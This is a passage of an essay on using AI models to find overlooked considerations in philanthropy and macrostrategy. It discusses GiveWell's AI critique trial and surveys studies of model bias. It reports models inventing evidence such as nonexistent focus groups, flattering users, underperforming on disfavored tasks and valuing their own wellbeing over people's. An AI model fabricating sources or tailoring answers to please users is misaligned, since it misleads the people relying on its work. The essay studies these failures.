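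Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) gives a reason that does concern quality. A text is stronger evidence that its view is worth thinking about if an expert wrote it than if a model produced exactly the same words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 5 of the arguments experts write are worth reading closely, but only 1 in 50 of those that people generate with a model. If a quick skim lets through 90% of the good arguments and 20% of the rest, about half of the experts' arguments that pass will be good, compared with about 1 in 12 of the model-generated ones.

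The reader could reach the same odds with AI-written texts if an expert had already discarded the bad ones. Goldstein's name on his article serves roughly this purpose, because it signals that a philosopher checked the argument and was willing to answer for it.

The journal *Ethics* has a different policy. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, it won't consider submissions that an AI has authored or co-authored, because AI tools can't take responsibility. It also considers it plagiarism to ask a model for objections to a thesis and present them as one's own. Authors who use such material must disclose which tools they used and how. If authors comply, journals will gradually build a public record of which objections came from models, and anyone looking for AI-generated finds could search it.

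Some authors may not comply with requirements to disclose AI use. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers' debates about AI have ignored the structural problems facing scholars who use it openly. Authors who expect readers to think less of an argument because it came from a model have a reason not to disclose its origin. The published record may therefore understate what models contribute.

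### What a changed priority looks like

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends grants to global health programmes and publishes estimates of how its research changes those grants, so it is a good place to look for considerations that change priorities. In 2023 its staff "red teamed" their four top charities, deliberately looking for ways their own research could be wrong. They found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* roughly estimates that this led to $37 million in grants that GiveWell wouldn't otherwise have made in 2024, and prevented $20 million in grants that it would have made. GiveWell made about $340 million in grants that year.

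Most of the change came from one mistake. GiveWell had relied on a single source for how many people a disease kills in each place. Comparing several sources showed that it had badly underestimated malaria in Chad, so it directed over $29 million to malaria programmes there. It had overestimated malaria in the Nigerian state of Anambra, so it decided not to renew a bed net campaign there.

GiveWell also found that it had underestimated how many children would get bed nets without its campaigns. It had assumed that 5% to 10% would have access to them, and now thinks that 25% to 30% of children under five would use nets from other sources. The correction lowered the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%, but it didn't change any grants, because the nets were still a good enough use of the money. So an objection can be new, correct and fairly large without being a crucial consideration,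 because whether it changes a decision depends on how close the alternatives are in value.

The data mistake is a modest example, because it shifted money between places and programmes while GiveWell's aims and methods stayed much the same. But it is still a practical standard for judging the third condition.

### GiveWell's trial of AI criticism

GiveWell lacked the staff to red team everything it funds, so between May and September 2025 it tested whether AI models could do some of that work (*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2025). Staff first gave a model a published report and asked for criticisms. Many of the criticisms repeated concerns already in the report, raised academic points that didn't affect the estimates, or were exaggerated.

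Staff then developed a longer procedure. A model searched the academic literature and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages. They gave this to a second model along with GiveWell's report and internal documents, such as notes from calls with experts. They told the second model to generate 20 to 30 possible criticisms without filtering them, check whether each was already in the report, estimate how much it would matter, and choose the best 15. The prompt also included questions such as why someone from the target community would say the programme won't work. They tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and by September thought ChatGPT gave the most consistently useful criticisms.

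Researchers who knew each programme then read the output and picked out the criticisms worth investigating. The table counts the ones GiveWell describes. "New" means the staff hadn't considered the point before.

| Programme | Criticisms generated | Worth investigating | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treating malnourished children | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis tests and treatment in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
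| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs for children | at least 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

That makes 17 useful criticisms out of roughly 100 or more, which fits GiveWell's own figure of about 15%. Only six of the 17 were new, so at most about 6% of all the criticisms were both useful and new.

The best of the six concerns malnutrition. Programmes weigh children on arrival and again on leaving, and GiveWell used the difference to estimate the effect of treatment. But a child's weight varies from day to day, partly with hydration, and children are more likely to enter a programme on a day when they weigh less. If a programme admits children under 7 kg, a child who usually weighs 7.1 kg might be admitted at 6.9 kg while dehydrated. If the child is back to 7.1 kg on leaving, the programme will record a gain of 0.2 kg even if the treatment did nothing,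 an effect called regression to the mean.

GiveWell agrees that regression to the mean probably inflates its estimate. It says its model also leaves out benefits such as antibiotics and medical referrals, which may offset the error, and it is exploring other ways to estimate the effect of treatment. The criticism came from an AI model, was new to the people working on the question and held up when they examined it. Regression to the mean is a textbook idea, but another textbook idea, comparing several data sources, moved tens of millions of dollars. The malnutrition criticism has not yet affected any grants.

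One of the syphilis criticisms concerns uninfected women who test positive. If 1% of pregnant women in a district have syphilis and the test wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of those who don't, then testing 10,000 women will produce 100 correct positives (assuming the test misses nobody) and 495 false ones, so only about 1 positive result in 6 is right. In a district where 10% are infected, about 2 in 3 are right. GiveWell hadn't explicitly modelled how false positives vary with the rate of infection. This could affect where the programme is worth running, though GiveWell doesn't claim that it will.

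An AI model's output on malaria vaccines raised the question of whether they would work less well against parasite strains that differ from the one they target. GiveWell cites research by Neafsey and colleagues that supports part of the concern. Over one year, the vaccine reduced malaria by about 50% when the parasites matched it and by about 33% when they didn't. GiveWell hasn't seen malaria experts treat this as a major concern, but it plans to ask them.

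The criticism that looks most like a crucial consideration, which GiveWell already had in mind, was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less keen to build piped water systems. GiveWell says that delaying piped water by even two years could substantially reduce people's welfare. In an extreme case, the programmes could leave people worse off. As evidence, the model cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that seem never to have taken place. GiveWell plans to investigate the concern by talking to officials and experts.

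### Old objections as a test of the models

GiveWell already knew about 11 of the useful criticisms, but they weren't in the documents that staff gave the models. The trial was therefore an informal version of the tests that Finnveden and others had proposed, in which the answers are withheld from the model. Another GiveWell team was doing a human review of the seasonal malaria drugs at the same time. The models raised some of the same concerns about monitoring as that review, which took several weeks of intensive work.

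In a reply on the EA Forum, Brendan Phillips, a researcher at GiveWell, clarified that the criticisms were missing from GiveWell's public writings as well as from the source documents. The models could still have learned similar points from the academic literature. That would be no problem for GiveWell, which wants to hear about relevant criticisms wherever they come from. But it means the test shows only that the models can find relevant points and apply them to a particular programme, not that they can think of something nobody has thought of.

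Phillips more or less accepts this. He describes the model as a "SuperGoogle" that researches a topic and looks for differences between the published literature and GiveWell's reports. It works best on programmes such as syphilis treatment, which have a large literature that GiveWell hasn't fully reviewed. Models rarely found anything about bed nets that GiveWell hadn't already considered, because GiveWell knows that subject thoroughly. They also did less well on malaria vaccines, which are new and have a smaller literature.

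Macrostrategy is a poor subject for these tools because its literature is small and the few dozen people who work on it have probably read most of what matters. A model would help them more with subjects they don't know, such as the history of arms control or the economics of growth, where there is plenty to read and a macrostrategist may have missed a result that changes an argument. GiveWell's results therefore give some support to feeding a model material from unrelated fields.

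### Why most of the criticisms were useless

About 85% of the criticisms were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or rested on a misunderstanding. Models often objected to data or methods that GiveWell doesn't use. They invented evidence more than once, including World Health Organization alerts about supplies of a syphilis drug. They also attached figures to their objections, such as a 15% to 25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without a sound basis. GiveWell thinks this may be because the models couldn't work with its cost-effectiveness estimates, which span several linked spreadsheets.

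That last weakness matters a lot for finding crucial considerations. In GiveWell's human review, the mistakes that shifted funding were about numbers, and staff needed the spreadsheets to see which grants would change. A model that can't read the spreadsheets can list objections but can't identify which are large enough to reverse a decision.

GiveWell reported in a post on the EA Forum that the models were no help at filtering their own results, even though the prompt told them to, so people had to do it. One commenter asked whether that time would have been better spent reading the literature. GiveWell hasn't tested this rigorously, but reports that each programme took about 75 minutes, including an hour reading the output. That comes to 7.5 hours for the six programmes, or 75 minutes for each new and useful criticism, plus the time to investigate it. GiveWell's researchers work more than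 70,000 hours a year, so even a modest improvement would justify this time. The post's author thinks AI criticism is worthwhile for lightly researched programmes, but not for those GiveWell knows well.

These figures describe models from mid-2025. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of criticisms were relevant, mainly because newer models invented less and understood its research better. It hadn't repeated the trial with the same prompts. It still didn't expect AI criticism to cause major changes in its grants, but it expected a first pass by a model to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

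### Several agents instead of one prompt

GiveWell had kept its method simple and doubted that a more complicated one would gain much. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a post on the same forum, argues against this view. Its author, who appears in the comments as Todd, used only GiveWell's public materials to build a system of several AI agents, each with a narrow task. One agent divides the programme into topics. Others investigate one topic each, with a note on which data GiveWell uses and which adjustments it has already made. Another checks every citation, and another runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much each criticism would change the result. Two agents then debate the remaining criticisms, and a final agent writes the report.

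Todd ran it on water chlorination for about $30. Of 31 criticisms, 30 passed the citation check and 28 survived the argument, so he reports that about 90% were sound, against 15% to 30% in GiveWell's trial. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because GiveWell's researchers decided which of their criticisms were useful, whereas Todd's own agents decided which of his were. He acknowledges that the filters may be too permissive. They rejected only 3 of the 31 criticisms, and in the Counterexample Game a model accepted nearly twice as many objections as people did.

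The system rated four of its criticisms as critical. One was that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* is resistant to chlorine. GiveWell's own model had also produced this criticism, but without a verified source. The others concerned the ages at which children are most vulnerable, people giving up chlorine over time, and gaps in seasonal transmission. The comparison would be much more informative if GiveWell's researchers judged the four without knowing which system had produced them.

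One reader asked whether GiveWell's published findings could have leaked into the model's training or searches. Todd replied that his system hadn't consulted GiveWell when checking claims and had found things GiveWell missed. Another reader noted that GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT while Todd used Claude, so any better result might come from the model rather than his system's design. Todd thinks any decent model would have done as well, but he hasn't tested this.

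The design still sensibly checks whether cited sources exist and runs the spreadsheet to put a checkable number on each criticism's effect. Both steps remove errors that GiveWell's staff otherwise had to catch by hand. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own system of agents, most of which play different critics while others control quality, and that this system performed better than the method in its post.

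### Checking documents

Some tools criticise any document a user submits. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built one for blog posts, called RoastMyPost. *Announcing RoastMyPost* says the tool runs separate checks, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on facts, arithmetic, forecasts, logical fallacies, spelling and links. It checks the text in chunks, which is simpler and cheaper than having an agent review the whole document. The announcement warns of a significant rate of false alarms and recommends using the tool to flag possible problems for a person to review.

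In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user reported that the tool had found two real errors in a post. But its fallacy check repeatedly flagged the introduction for wild leaps of logic, presumably because the justification was in the second half, which the check hadn't processed. Another user clicked through many of the flags and saw almost none that required a change. The fact check on that user's post seems to have mixed up the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. The developer agreed that some of the checks were wrong and said that the fallacy check was too aggressive.

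In the case most relevant to crucial considerations, a third user found that the tool marked a post's main thesis as false and cited as proof most of the arguments the post was arguing against. A fact checker that compares claims with what it finds online will tend to reject any idea that contradicts accepted opinion, including a correct one. It is better suited to checking the figures and sources an argument depends on than to judging its conclusion.

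The tool may help with selection in a more modest way. One person who tried it on drafts of philosophical posts found it somewhat useful for seeing how readers might misunderstand them. Another suggested letting users reply to each comment, correct the tool's mistakes, and see whether any objection remained. GiveWell's researchers had found this kind of exchange helpful when they asked a model for sources and challenged its weak arguments.

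The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate potentially high-impact research, has designed a more systematic comparison. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes having GPT-5 Pro evaluate 59 papers on the same criteria that human experts had used to review them. One criterion is relevance to global priorities, so the comparison should show how far the model agrees with experts about whether research bears on important decisions. It would be a better test of selection than user reports, which include only the examples people choose to mention.

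### Searching the literature

Showing that an idea is new requires searching for earlier versions of it. Himmelreich and Meyer's *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (February 2026) presents PhilLit, a tool for searching the philosophical literature. Given a topic or question, PhilLit writes an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around the main debates and positions, with an annotated bibliography. A review costs about $9 to $13 for users who pay by usage. Himmelreich and Meyer intend it as a starting point for reading and don't want people to paste its output into their papers.

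PhilLit runs on Claude but finds papers only by searching academic sources, such as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the index PhilPapers. It then checks each bibliographic detail against those databases and deletes whatever it can't confirm. Himmelreich and Meyer say that a bibliography may therefore lack a volume number but won't contain invented details. Such errors are the easiest kind to check. PhilLit's summary of a real, correctly cited paper can still misstate its argument, and Himmelreich and Meyer list accurate interpretation among the qualities they haven't yet measured.

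In two planned studies, philosophers would assess reviews of subjects they already know well. This is a good design because only someone who knows a field can notice what a review leaves out. That is also a problem for ordinary users, who turn to an AI tool when they don't know the field.

Himmelreich and Meyer criticize ChatGPT for citing obscure Reddit posts, and they built PhilLit to ignore such sources. But much of the discussion of macrostrategy is on forums and blogs or in private correspondence. A tool that searches only academic databases could easily miss a crucial consideration that forum users have discussed for years, and someone using it to check for novelty might conclude that the consideration was new.

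Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which an AI system called OpenScholar outperformed doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at summarising scientific literature, at under a penny per summary. Experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine assessed the summaries. Philosophy may benefit less for now. When introducing PhilLit, the editor of Daily Nous mentioned trying a tool for synthesising science that *Nature* had discussed and finding that it had access to little philosophy.

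Some philosophers look forward to having AI help them find papers. Richard Yetter Chappell enjoys writing and discussing philosophy but not searching for papers, and would happily hand over part of the search once AI agents can do it well. Himmelreich says he spends too much time opening tabs and still discovers months later that he missed crucial publications. Another commenter, Michel, asked whether people would miss fewer papers in the long run. They will probably miss fewer at first, while they still search in the old ways too, but in a few years they may rely on the tool alone. Everyone who uses it would then miss whatever it systematically overlooks.

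### Predicting philosophers' objections

Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* describes a small experiment prompted by the response to PhilLit. Kelly Truelove, a reader, gave ChatGPT the post about PhilLit and asked it to predict the comments before it read them. It predicted curiosity, along with doubts about reliability, hidden bias and the loss of skills among graduate students. Commenters raised some of these points, but many objected to the whole idea because they regard finding and reading other people's work as part of doing philosophy and think nobody should want to hand it over.

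ChatGPT had predicted the objections to how the tool works but underestimated the objection to its purpose. Crucial considerations are often objections to a purpose, since they show that someone has been trying to do the wrong thing. After reading the comments, the model explained its mistake fluently, but this is little evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any error. This is a single trial. Researchers could repeat it with macrostrategy papers, if the model's training data didn't include the later objections to them.

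### What philosophers report

In the discussion of Truelove's experiment, philosophers disagreed about whether models had given them anything of value. Daniel Weltman wrote that, apart from computer code, he had never read AI output that was much better than a waste of his time. Another commenter, Tanya Polarbear, uses models to learn mathematics, physics and history. She tells a model what she knows, asks it to identify the gaps, and asks follow-up questions until she understands.

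Eric Steinhart had read about half a dozen papers by the physicist Xiao-Gang Wen but didn't know enough physics to tell where Wen moved from established results to speculation. He reported that GPT-5, when asked, sorted the claims into established science, fairly secure ideas, and speculation. Steinhart then went back to the papers and concluded that the model hadn't made anything up. He also learned that physicists in two fields disagree sharply about such matters. This is good summarising, and it could prevent someone from building an argument on a speculative claim, but the ideas were Wen's and the assessments were presumably those of other physicists.

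One commenter in that discussion, posting as Caligula's Goat, argues that models can't generate new ideas, partly because only agents can create ideas and models have no beliefs or desires. Even if that is right about the meaning of "idea", it doesn't settle whether a model can help in the search. GiveWell's staff hadn't considered that ordinary changes in children's weight might explain part of their results until they read a model's output, and they didn't need to know whether the model believed it.

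## Measurements of the biases that models bring to the search

GiveWell's staff could judge the criticisms that a model gave them, but not the ones it left out. A bias is a consistent lean towards some answers, whether or not they are right. It can keep an idea from appearing when the model generates ideas, or lead the model to mark the idea down when it selects among them.

*Answer Engine Optimisation* (2026), an EA Forum post, gives an example of bias in generation. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on six questions that an ordinary donor might ask, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched evidence-based charity recommendations. A question about the best charities in the world averaged 4.3, and "how can i help animals" averaged 1.3. The answers about animals dealt mostly with pets, wildlife and sponsoring individual animals, and hardly mentioned farmed animals. When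 asked why, all three models gave credible, data-based arguments about the scale of the problem. The exercise took an hour, and the follow-up question implied that the omission was a mistake, so the models may have been agreeing with the user. Still, they could clearly make the case for farmed animals and hadn't done so until someone named the subject.

Bias in selection is easier to detect than bias in generation. An experimenter can put an idea that experts rate highly in a list and see where a model ranks it. To detect bias in generation, the experimenter has to know which idea is missing. Suppose a bias reduces how often an idea appears from 1 in 10 answers to 1 in 1,000. Without the bias, the idea would appear about ten times in 100 answers, but with it there is about a 90% chance that the idea never appears. Someone who already has the idea can notice that it is missing, but anyone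 else would read 100 sensible answers and have no reason to suspect a bias.

A model's biases can come from its training text, the feedback its developers trained it on, the developers' own interests, the user's wording and documents, or a preference for text like its own. These sources overlap, and few experiments separate them completely.

### What is common in the training text

Pretraining makes a model more likely to give answers that are common in its training text. Researchers measure this effect by asking open questions without hinting at an answer, counting the model's answers, and comparing the counts with a baseline, such as the answers people give.

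*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), another EA Forum post, did this for causes and careers. In May 2026 it asked seven models, some in several settings, where they would give money if they had some and which jobs are morally best, for a total of ten answers to each question. The table counts how many answers named each cause.

| Cause | Answers about money (of 10) | Answers about jobs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
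| Effective global health work | 10 | 5 |
| Effective animal welfare work | 3 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk from AI | 6 | 8 |
| Other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics | 3 | 8 |

Eight of the ten answers about money ranked global health first, and seven of the ten about jobs ranked AI risk first or second. Many answers used concepts from effective altruism, and some named the movement.

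One commenter suggested that the models may just be giving the most common answer in their training text. Few people write about where to give money or which job is best without starting from a particular cause, and many of those who do are effective altruists. This explanation fits the results fairly well. The author found no stronger tendency in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini, and another commenter got similar answers in English from the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. A third reported that Claude and Grok tend to favour functional decision theory, which is popular among Rationalists, over theories that academic specialists prefer. If the explanation is right, a small group that writes a lot online can influence a model's answers more than a larger group of experts who write less.

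A macrostrategist who asks a model for neglected priorities will most likely get priorities that effective altruists already work on, and could easily mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation of them.

A model's average answer can also match people's average even when its answers leave out the unusual views. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) started from a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about whether science describes reality, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. For each person, they told GPT-3.5-turbo to play someone with the same background and rate the same statements. On a typical statement, the model's average was within 9 points of the human average. But the human ratings had a larger spread, by about 15 points for physicists and 12 for philosophers. The model's ratings clustered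 in a bell curve, whereas people's were spread fairly evenly or concentrated towards one end of the scale. The model's answers were also more consistent with each other than people's were.

Part of the missing spread is an artefact of the method. The prompt for each physicist gave only a few facts, such as field and years of experience, and left out most of what makes physicists disagree. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model. But the result is still a reason for caution when simulating a panel of experts to look for objections, because a view that 5% of experts hold strongly could be the important objection even though it barely affects the average.

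### Forced choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices to measure how models weigh one outcome against another. Open questions show only which causes a model names. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which was preferable, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They also reversed the order of each pair, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

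They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chose it. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and spread σₓ, and likewise for y, then

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. When one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent. Larger models were more coherent. The largest ones had less than a 1% chance of choosing in a circle, with x over y, y over z and z over x.

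For things that come in quantities, such as lives saved, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

utility = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity. If two goods have the same a, then N₁ units of one are worth N₂ units of the other when

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a).

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such rates are sensitive to small errors because they depend exponentially on the gap between the two values of b. If a is 1, an error of 0.7 in that gap doubles or halves the rate.

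Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had produced this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models neutral options such as "Depends" and found that the models chose these options in 48% to 100% of their stated preferences, depending on the model.

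This shows that GPT-4o doesn't always rank nationalities, but the ranking could still be meaningful. Training may have taught the model to answer "no preference" on obviously sensitive subjects, and Mazeika and colleagues expected a model to deny such preferences if asked directly. Which format matters more depends on the use. A foundation that asks a model about the value of lives in two countries will probably get the neutral answer, but asking it to cut 200 ideas to 20 forces choices, and a lean too weak to appear in conversation may then determine which ideas are kept. Allowing the model to report ties would reduce this effect.

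In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect a model's other behavior. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and promised that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome that the model had ranked high or low. A panel of three other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The panel could detect better work, since entries whose prompt stressed the importance of doing well won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that encouragement.

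*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depends on who receives it. This seems to conflict with the finding on quality, but persistence and quality are different measures, so both findings could be right. For the search, it matters more whether a model's preferences affect its advice, and Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' donation advice matched their preferences.

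Asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for observing its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to the environment and to the other player's payoff in their answers than in their choices.

### What feedback training rewards

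If the people who rate a model's answers prefer to hear that they are right, training on their ratings will teach the model to agree. Researchers can measure this sycophancy by asking the model the same question twice, once as a user who favours a plan and once as a user who opposes it. If the model endorses the plan 80% of the time for supporters and 50% of the time for opponents, the 30-point gap is the effect of the user's opinion.

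Another method is to ask the people who receive the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to give to charity, discussed the decision with a language model or a human adviser, and then decided again. They rated the model's advice 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic than the human advisers', meaning closer to their initial opinion and more reassuring about it. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 74% of the people advised by the model gave it a higher sycophancy rating than the average for human advisers.

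People may have found the model's advice persuasive as well as agreeable, since it was far more likely than a human adviser to give reasons for its recommendations. But the advice had no detectable effect on how much they donated. Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain those differences. The experiment can't show that the agreement was a mistake, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. But if someone is testing a plan and the plan is bad, reassurance that leaves it unchanged is a failure.

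Sycophancy can affect both steps of the search. A model may leave out an objection that would upset the user, or overrate an idea because the user seems proud of it. This can happen even if the user states no opinion. A commenter on *The AIs seem like EAs* warned that models are very good at working out who is prompting them and adapt to that person in subtle ways. Macrostrategy has a distinctive vocabulary, so a question about "existential risk" reveals a lot about the person asking. Users can reduce the problem by presenting their own idea as a stranger's, or by asking for the best case on each side in separate conversations.

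Feedback training can also discourage unpopular views. Cooper and colleagues only conjectured that safety training makes models worse at questioning accepted ideas, but the competition run by Zhou and Ackerman gives some indirect evidence. In one version, the sponsor promised to fund something harmful that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Even when the models didn't refuse outright, they wrote worse entries, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written without a sponsor, and 29.9% for grant abstracts.

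If the same thing happens with arguments, a user who asks for the strongest case for an unpopular conclusion may get a weak one and decide that no better case exists. This extrapolates a long way from the experiment, because a harmful cause isn't the same as an unpopular idea, and the task was always harmless. A model's reluctance to commit to an answer is easier to overcome. In *The AIs seem like EAs*, asking which jobs are morally best usually produced no concrete advice, but adding that people disagree and that the model should pick an answer using its best judgement produced a ranked list.

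### The developer's interests

An AI company chooses its model's training feedback and standing instructions, and it gains or loses from some of the model's answers. This conflict of interest is strongest on questions about AI itself, such as whether to slow its development, how strictly to regulate it, and whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. These questions are also among the main subjects of macrostrategy.

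Some answers seem to reflect the developer's aims. When asked the question about giving money, Grok emphasised space exploration and truth-seeking, for instance through funding scientific research, in line with the stated mission of its developer, xAI. Elon Musk founded both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, so the emphasis on space also suits his other business. Another commenter on the post asked several chatbots how they would distribute one million dollars. The chatbot from Ecosia, a search engine that pays for tree planting, would have given most of it to Ecosia's own reforestation projects.

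Developers' interests don't easily explain other results. Anthropic's founders and staff have many links with effective altruism, yet Claude's answers were no closer to the movement's ideas than those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's forced choices favoured its own wellbeing over that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems over that of some people. OpenAI has no obvious reason to want this, and science fiction in the training text is at least as likely a cause. A model with this bias might still exaggerate the case for giving AI systems moral status.

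A developer's home country doesn't fully explain a model's biases either. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) asked models to compare countries on subjective qualities such as having "better vibes". An American, a French and a Chinese model all leaned towards poorer countries (the Global South).

All this evidence is indirect, because none of these tests was designed to isolate the effect of a company's interests. A more direct test would describe the same safety incident or policy proposal several times, changing only the company's name, to see whether a model judges its own developer more favourably. Replacing the names removes that favouritism, but it wouldn't reveal a bias towards the whole industry, such as underrating the case for stopping AI development.

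### The wording and sources that the user supplies

A model's answer depends on the whole prompt, so a user can introduce a bias without meaning to. Experimenters measure this by changing only one part of the prompt and seeing how much the answer changes.

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the forced-choice method with 50 outcomes, collecting over 1.2 million choices from five models. They told the models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. In a fifth condition, they asked the question without any such context. The broad order hardly changed, and the rankings from any two conditions had an average correlation of 0.96. For instance, the models ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two conditions.

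The relative value that models placed on different outcomes changed a good deal between conditions. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five conditions was 2.47 times the smallest, so a model that valued one outcome at twice another in one condition might value it at nearly five times as much in another. For about one pair in ten, the ratio changed more than twentyfold, probably in part because dividing by a utility close to zero gives extreme ratios. Human life and animal welfare were among the least stable subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none in the other conditions.

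These results matter for setting priorities because choosing between two good causes usually depends on the ratio of their value. A foundation can trust a model to rank averting a nuclear war above receiving $100, but that ranking gives it no new information.

Rewording a question to check an answer may also falsely reassure users. In the tests on countries, paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 10% of the comparisons for one Llama model, whereas changing the task did so in 37%. All five models also leaned further towards rich countries when asked the bare question than they did on average. A better check is to ask for the same judgement in a grant memo, a hostile review and a letter to a friend.

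Small cues in a prompt can also have large effects. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version of a product when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure instead of practical use. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had models divide money among people asking for help. The median model gave $165 more to people whose trouble had a structural cause than to people who seemed to have caused their own. Telling the models to decide by merit raised the gap to $381, which makes some sense, but telling them to decide by need also raised it, to $280, although being at fault doesn't make a person need less. Naming a criterion can therefore strengthen a bias unrelated to it.

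The post on effective altruism gained a caveat within a week about how much wording matters. The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, put the question about money to three chatbots in her own words, and their answers showed less of the movement's influence. Most of the difference came from her using the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest from small changes, such as asking what it would "do with" the money instead of where it would "give" it. In another commenter's test, a parent described taking a son to hospital and asked how to help families with fewer options. Gemini's replies contained nothing like effective altruism. Mentioning religion had less effect. Asked about Jewish charitable obligations, Claude and ChatGPT both gave mostly traditional advice but still recommended some highly cost-effective global giving.

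Sources can bias a model as much as wording. *Answer Engine Optimisation* reports that ChatGPT, when asked about impactful charities, based much of its answer on one website of questionable quality, probably because the page had a plain address and clear headings. It advises charities to publish pages whose titles match donors' questions, and anyone else promoting a cause can do the same. A priority that nobody has recognised has no such pages, so letting a model search the web may push that priority further down the model's ranking.

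### Models' preference for text like their own

Models may overrate text written by models. One plausible reason is that a model learns certain habits of style when its developers reward them, then treats the same habits as signs of quality when it judges. To measure the preference, researchers need human ratings of both kinds of text, because the model-written text might really be better. Then

preference = (model's rating − experts' rating, averaged over model-written text) − (the same difference, averaged over human-written text).

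If a model overrates model-written arguments by 0.3 and human-written ones by 0.1, its preference for model-written arguments is 0.2. Subtracting the 0.1 removes the effect of any general tendency to overrate arguments.

The best figures on bias in judging arguments are for Qwen 3.6-27B, which gave very high scores to weak model-written critiques about three times as often as to weak human-written ones. In a list with equal numbers of weak critiques from models and humans, about three quarters of those it rated this highly would be model-written. Part of the gap comes from how Cooper and colleagues chose the critiques.

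The Counterexample Game comes closer to testing how a model judges its own work, because Claude Opus 4.5 generated the counterexamples itself and accepted them about twice as often as people did. Drucker and Mahowald didn't include human-written counterexamples, so Opus might have been just as lenient with those.

Zhou and Ackerman found that models encouraged to do well wrote longer essays with more rare words, and that a panel of models was more likely to choose longer essays as winners. Another model, working from a checklist, also found deeper arguments and more coherent endings in the encouraged essays. The panel may therefore have been rewarding quality, length or both. An experimenter could test the effect of length by lengthening an essay without improving its argument.

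In an automated search, the same model often generates ideas and then selects among them. Its two biases would reinforce each other, because the model is most likely to approve the kinds of ideas it is most likely to produce. A person's rough note about an unusual idea would do badly against a hundred polished paragraphs. Si and colleagues reduced this problem for their human reviewers by having a model rewrite every idea in the same style. That would probably help less if a model were the judge, because every idea would be in a model's style, and the rewriting might drop whatever was unusual about a person's idea.

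### Can rerunning a model remove the bias?

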